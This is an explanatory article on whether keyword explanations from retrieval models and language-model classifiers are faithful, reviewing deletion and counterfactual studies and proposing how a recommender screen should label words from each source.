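| car | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.60 |
| garage | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.08 |
| repair | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Total | | | 5.17 |

Each product is an exact part of the score, even though no word occurs in both texts. The methods for a word-counting model, including contrastive scores, therefore apply. Users would need to know that a listed word may be absent from one text or both, and some entries will look strange. An engineer who complained that "leaning" was missing from the telecoms list might be more puzzled by listed words that appear in neither text.

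The explanation is also exact only for the last step. The table shows that "vehicle" contributed 1.89, but not why the network gave it a weight of 0.9 for a text about car repair. If the reason is an error like the one behind "cud" and "CUDA", which Kim and colleagues also found in Splade, the list may show signs of the error but can't explain it.

A designer who wants to keep BM25 can train an embedding model to fill in what BM25 misses, as in *Complementing Lexical Retrieval with Semantic Residual Embedding*. Only the BM25 part of the final score can be split into shared words, so a screen could show "shared words 60%, similarity of meaning 40%", with a word list under the first figure only. The job recommender could show its three parts in a similar way.

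### Explanations in other units

Some researchers have stopped using words as the unit of explanation. Opitz and colleagues describe a system by Opitz and Frank in which separate sections of the embedding represent aspects of meaning such as negation or number. "Two men are singing" and "Three men are singing" have a similarity of 0.76, and the breakdown shows that the shared concepts raised the score while the different quantities lowered it. A word list would include "two" and "three" as unshared words but wouldn't show how much the difference mattered.

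*Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) trains a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each embedding from a finished model as a small number of active features. Each feature gets a short description. In a test of these descriptions, people saw a query, two passages, and the descriptions and strengths of the features in each, and had to say which passage the model had ranked higher. They were right more than 90% of the time, which is good evidence that the features track the model's scores. It is less clear that the descriptions helped, since people could have compared the strengths without understanding what the features meant.

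Another approach is to make each number in the embedding the answer to a yes/no question, such as whether the text is about sports. The similarity then depends on which questions get the same answer for both texts, and the program can show those questions as its reasons. In a case study in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (2026), questions about details such as a numerical threshold or an unsafe condition got a "yes" only for the text that contained the detail. For the telecoms notes, a planner might find "Both jobs involve work above a flat roof" more useful than "flat, 3.33".

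Finding the right questions is difficult. Opitz and colleagues noted in 2025 that these question-based embeddings did not yet seem to match ordinary ones in quality, probably because no set of questions suits every kind of text. The answers can also be wrong, since they come from a language model or from a smaller network trained on its answers. The similarity follows exactly from the answers, but readers can't tell a wrong "yes" from a right one just by looking at it.

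## Are the keywords a language model names the ones it used?

A system can let a language model choose the class instead of counting the neighbours' votes. The program still retrieves similar earlier notes, but it puts them and their classes into a prompt with the new note and asks the model which action fits best. It then asks which words in the new note led to that choice. For the flat-roof job, the model might list "drilling, flat roof, landlord". An engineer would probably prefer this list to one that contains "abov".

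A language model writes its list of keywords as it writes any other text, by predicting likely next words from the prompt and from what it has written so far. The list looks like an overlap list, but no similarity score produces it, so a reader has no sum to check it against. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on such self-explanations, argues that a model has no access to information about how it made its prediction, so its explanation is unlikely to come from real introspection. The listed words could still be the ones the model used, and researchers can test that by hiding those words from the model.

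### Sufficient regions and necessary keywords

Fragkathoulas and Chlapanis (2024), in *Local Explanations and Self-Explanations for Assessing Faithfulness in black-box LLMs*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on question answering. Each model received a question from a real user and a passage from Wikipedia. It wrote a line of reasoning, some keywords from the passage and a short answer. The check had three steps:

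1. The program cuts the passage into three equal parts and gives the model one part at a time. A part that is enough for a correct answer is a sufficient region.
2. It cuts each sufficient region into five groups of words and replaces one group at a time with an underscore. If the answer becomes wrong, that group counts as necessary keywords.
3. It compares the words the model named with the regions and groups it has found.

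For a sufficient region *s*, let *r*(*s*) be 1 if at least one named keyword lies in the region and 0 if none does. Let *n*(*s*) be the share of its necessary groups that contain a named keyword. The faithfulness score for the question is

$$f = \max_{s} \frac{r(s) + n(s)}{2}$$

If a region has two necessary groups and the model named a word from one of them, the score is (1 + 0.5)/2, or 0.75. These steps take at most 19 runs of the model per question, however long the passage is. Fragkathoulas and Chlapanis count 16, apparently leaving out the three runs in the first step.

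The researchers started with 790 questions and kept the 311 that GPT-4o could not answer without the passage, so that its answers had to come from the passage.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly with the passage | 224 | 227 |
| Of these, questions with a sufficient region | 119 | 177 |
| Of these, questions with necessary keywords | 100 | 149 |
| Average score on the 62 questions that both models completed | 0.653 | 0.691 |

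These scores are less impressive than they look, because a model gets half the marks for naming any word in the right third of the passage. If every list included such a word, the named words came from only 31% of the necessary groups for GPT-3.5 and 38% for GPT-4o. There is no penalty for naming too many words, so a model that listed the whole passage would score 1. Three questions could account for the gap between the two models, and Fragkathoulas and Chlapanis call their results preliminary.

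The test is easier to pass in question answering than in classification. One of their examples asks when the Watts riots started and ended. If the program hides "August 11 to 16, 1965", the model can't answer, so a model that names its answer as a keyword does well on the test. By contrast, an engineer's note rarely contains the name of the recommended action, and the evidence for it may be spread over several words.

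### Early tests on classification

In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT classify 100 sentences from film reviews and name the most important words, about a fifth of each sentence. They deleted these words all at once and counted how often the class changed, then did the same with words chosen by LIME and by single-word deletion.

| Words deleted | Class changed, when ChatGPT explained first | Class changed, when ChatGPT classified first |
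|---|---|---|
| Named by ChatGPT | 34% | 31% |
| Chosen by LIME | 40% | 31% |
| Chosen by single-word deletion | 29% | 17% |

In tests by Huang and colleagues, ChatGPT's words did about as well as LIME's, which took about 20 minutes per sentence to find. However, the methods chose very different words, and the researchers suspect that their tests were too coarse to distinguish good lists from bad ones. ChatGPT gave its confidence as a written number, usually a round one. Deleting a single word left that number unchanged for 82.6% of words when ChatGPT explained before classifying, and for 54.5% when it classified first.

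Asking for keywords also made the classification less accurate. ChatGPT classified about 92% of the sentences correctly when that was its only task, and about 80% to 88% when it also had to explain its answers. A designer who adds such a request to a working system should therefore measure its accuracy again.

When Huang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to score every word in a sentence, it gave very few distinct values, on average 2.7 or 5.7 per sentence depending on the prompt. If the prompt contained a worked example in which "the" scored 0.163, ChatGPT tended to give "the" 0.163 in new sentences too. A score that a model writes beside a word is generated text, so a designer shouldn't print it in the same column as a calculated word score.

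Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, set a stricter test. They replaced the named words with a marker for redacted text and asked for the class again in a new conversation, allowing "unknown" as an answer. A list passed if the model could no longer classify the text. The largest Llama 2 model did well at judging whether one text follows from another and at a simple puzzle about where a person is, in which only two words matter. It did badly on film reviews, where the much smaller Mistral 7B did far better than any other model. Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on the model and the task, and that users should not trust self-explanations in general.

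They also point out that a model could pass without any insight into itself, because its explanations will match its behaviour if it imitates people well enough both when it classifies and when it explains. For the large Llama 2 model, it made little difference whether the prompt asked what "you" would answer or what "a human" would. This kind of faithfulness would fail when the model's choice had an unusual cause, such as a quirk of its training data, which is when a user most needs to know the cause.

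### The named word and the best word

A more recent experiment compares the word a model names with the best word it could have named. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) had two Tulu-2 models, versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, judge the sentiment of tweets and name the single most important word in each. They hid that word and ran the model again. They also hid every word in turn to find the one whose removal most lowered the model's probability for its chosen class.

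| Word hidden | Class changed, 7B model | Class changed, 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| Named by the model | 12.4% | 13.4% |
| Found by deletion | 34.2% | 30.4% |

The second row gives an upper limit, because the program chose those words with almost the same test it used to score them. With two classes, if hiding any single word changes the class, hiding the word the program chose does. So about two thirds of the tweets had no single decisive word for the model to name. In the remaining third, the models named a decisive word only about 36% and 44% of the time.

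The 13B model did worse than the 7B model on two other tasks. Hiding the named word changed the class for 18% of sentence pairs, compared with 20% for the 7B model, and for 19% of news articles, compared with 25%.

Doi and colleagues then trained the models to name the word that deletion had found. For tweets, the share of named words that changed the class rose from 12% to 30% for the smaller model and from 14% to 26% for the larger one. Training on the correct classes alone helped little or not at all. Five of the six combinations of model and task improved, but the smaller model got worse on news. The training used 50,000 examples, so a developer must first run many deletion tests. After that, the model can name its words without extra runs for each note.

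### Rewriting the named words

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. In one version of the test, a model lists the words that caused the label and then changes as few of them as possible so that the label will flip. The program gives the edited text back to the model to classify. The label flipped in these percentages of cases:

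| Model (billions of parameters) | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (1) | 3.5 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3 (3) | 46.2 | 24.8 |
| Llama 3 (8) | 93.5 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3 (70) | 89.4 | 87.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5) | 11.6 | 55.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 (3) | 28.6 | 71.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7) | 80.9 | 85.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 (14) | 73.9 | 83.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 (32) | 82.4 | 90.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 (72) | 82.9 | 92.0 |

These figures are much higher than those for the tweets, but rewriting a word is a different test from hiding it. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" removes evidence for one label and adds evidence for the other, so the new word may cause the flip. In an engineer's note, replacing "customer" with "trench" could turn a hoist job into a dig even if "customer" had played no part in the original choice. A high flip rate shows that a model can write a text that it will put in the other class, but it is weaker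 evidence that the listed words decided the first one.

Kalyvas and colleagues also let the models edit freely, without listing words first. The average flip rate was nearly the same with the list (63%) as without it (62%), and listing raised the rate in 11 of 20 comparisons, although they write that it lowers the rate. Listing did lower it for the three largest Qwen models on both tasks, while more of these models' edits fell on passages that people had marked as evidence. Their explanations therefore became more plausible but less faithful. One possible reason for the lower flip rate is that the edits were also smaller, which would make a flip less likely whichever words the model had listed.

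### Do larger and newer models do better?

Kalyvas and colleagues estimate that each doubling in size adds 12 percentage points to the flip rate. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, studied self-explanations more generally in 75 models from 13 families and found that larger and more capable models were more faithful on every measure they considered.

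*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a less regular pattern. It tests whether a model's explanations help a second model predict the first one's behaviour. Every model's explanations helped, correcting between 11.0% and 36.5% of the second model's wrong predictions. The benefit grew with size among the Qwen 3 models but showed no clear trend among proprietary ones, and more reasoning before the answer brought limited gains. The paper suggests that size matters little above a modest level of capability. The film review results in the table above fit this, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama model did slightly better than the 70-billion-parameter one, but the sentence pair results don't.

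Neither of these broader studies tested keyword lists. The keyword tests described here used models from 2024 or earlier, so their percentages may not hold for the strongest systems of 2026. A company that uses a newer model would have to hide the named words in its own notes and see whether the recommended class changes.

It would also have to choose a measure, and the choice matters. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, found that faithfulness measures, including the one from Madsen and colleagues, can disagree substantially about the same explanations. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that the existing tests don't suit self-explanations at all, partly because language models react to tiny changes in their input. This sensitivity makes the comparison with random words even more important. It is also a good reason to run the unchanged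 note several times, because if the class varies without any deletion, a change after a deletion is only weak evidence that the model used the deleted words.

The same problem occurs when models name whole sentences instead of keywords. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) tested input sentences that models named as the basis for texts they had written. The named sentences alone reproduced the output less well than the rest of the input did, as measured by sentence similarity.

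The wording of the request can also change the reasons a model gives. In *LEX-EC* (2026), models judged a writer's personality from a text. A prompt that asked for linguistic reasons raised the share of explanations based on language from 50.0% to 67.7%. The kind of reason given did not reliably indicate whether the judgement was right.

*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) had more success in telling right predictions from wrong ones. It compared a language model's explanations with the evidence words of a separate linear classifier. A mismatch between the two may therefore be a useful warning of an error. But the classifier's words show what predicts the class in its own training data, and the language model may have used something else.

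### Three sources of keywords

A system that retrieves notes and then asks a language model to choose can draw its keywords from three places:

| Source | What the words show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Shared with the retrieved notes | The words occur in both texts. With a word-counting retriever, their scores also show how much each added to the similarity. | Whether the language model used them when it chose |
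| Named by the language model | The model gave these words when the program asked for reasons. | Whether the choice depended on them |
| Found by deletion | The class changed when the program removed these words. | Why they mattered, and whether other words mattered too |

Shared words partly explain the recommendation even when a language model chooses the class, because they help determine which notes, and so which classes, the model receives. The words the model names may not reflect this at all. If four of the five retrieved notes were hoist jobs, the model may have chosen that class because it was the most common, and no word in the new note would be the direct reason.

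A deletion test can include the retrieval step or leave it out. Removing "tree" but keeping the same retrieved notes in the prompt tests whether the language model needed the word. Repeating the retrieval without "tree" as well tests the whole system. The word might matter only in the second test, if its only effect was to bring in the hoist notes. A planning agent who asks why the system recommended a hoist needs the second result, while a developer looking for a fault needs both.

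Deletion has other limits besides unnatural inputs. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) warns that results depend on whether the program masks a word or replaces it, so a developer should compare only results that use the same method. Huang and colleagues add that a language model can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence. A word may therefore have mattered even if the class stays the same without it.

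The words a model names are probably most useful as candidates for deletion. With five named words, six extra runs are enough to remove each one alone and then all of them together. Testing every word in a note of 21 different words takes 21 runs. However, testing only the named words can miss decisive ones. The Tulu-2 models failed to name a decisive word in more than half of the tweets that had one. The longer search is worthwhile when a wrong action would have serious consequences.

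### What a mixed display should tell its user

A screen that shows words from several sources should keep them apart and give each group a label that states only what the program knows. For an invented hoist recommendation, it could read:

- Also in the earlier hoist notes: pole, tree, customer
- The recommendation changes without: tree
- Reasons given by the language model: tree, leaning (removing "leaning" alone did not change the recommendation)

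If nobody has tested the model's reasons, the third label should include the words "not checked". If no single deletion changes the class, the second line should say so. An agent might mistake a blank line for a fault, and words from another list would mislead him.

Only the deletion test shows that the recommendation depended on a word, but users may take a word that appears in all three lists as confirmed three times. The lists also aren't independent. The retrieved notes are in the prompt, so the model may name "tree" partly because several hoist notes contain it.

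A language model reads the whole note, so the display could also address complaints like the one about "leaning". An engineer who thinks the list is missing a word could click on that word in the note, and the program could rerun the system without it and show whether the recommendation changes.
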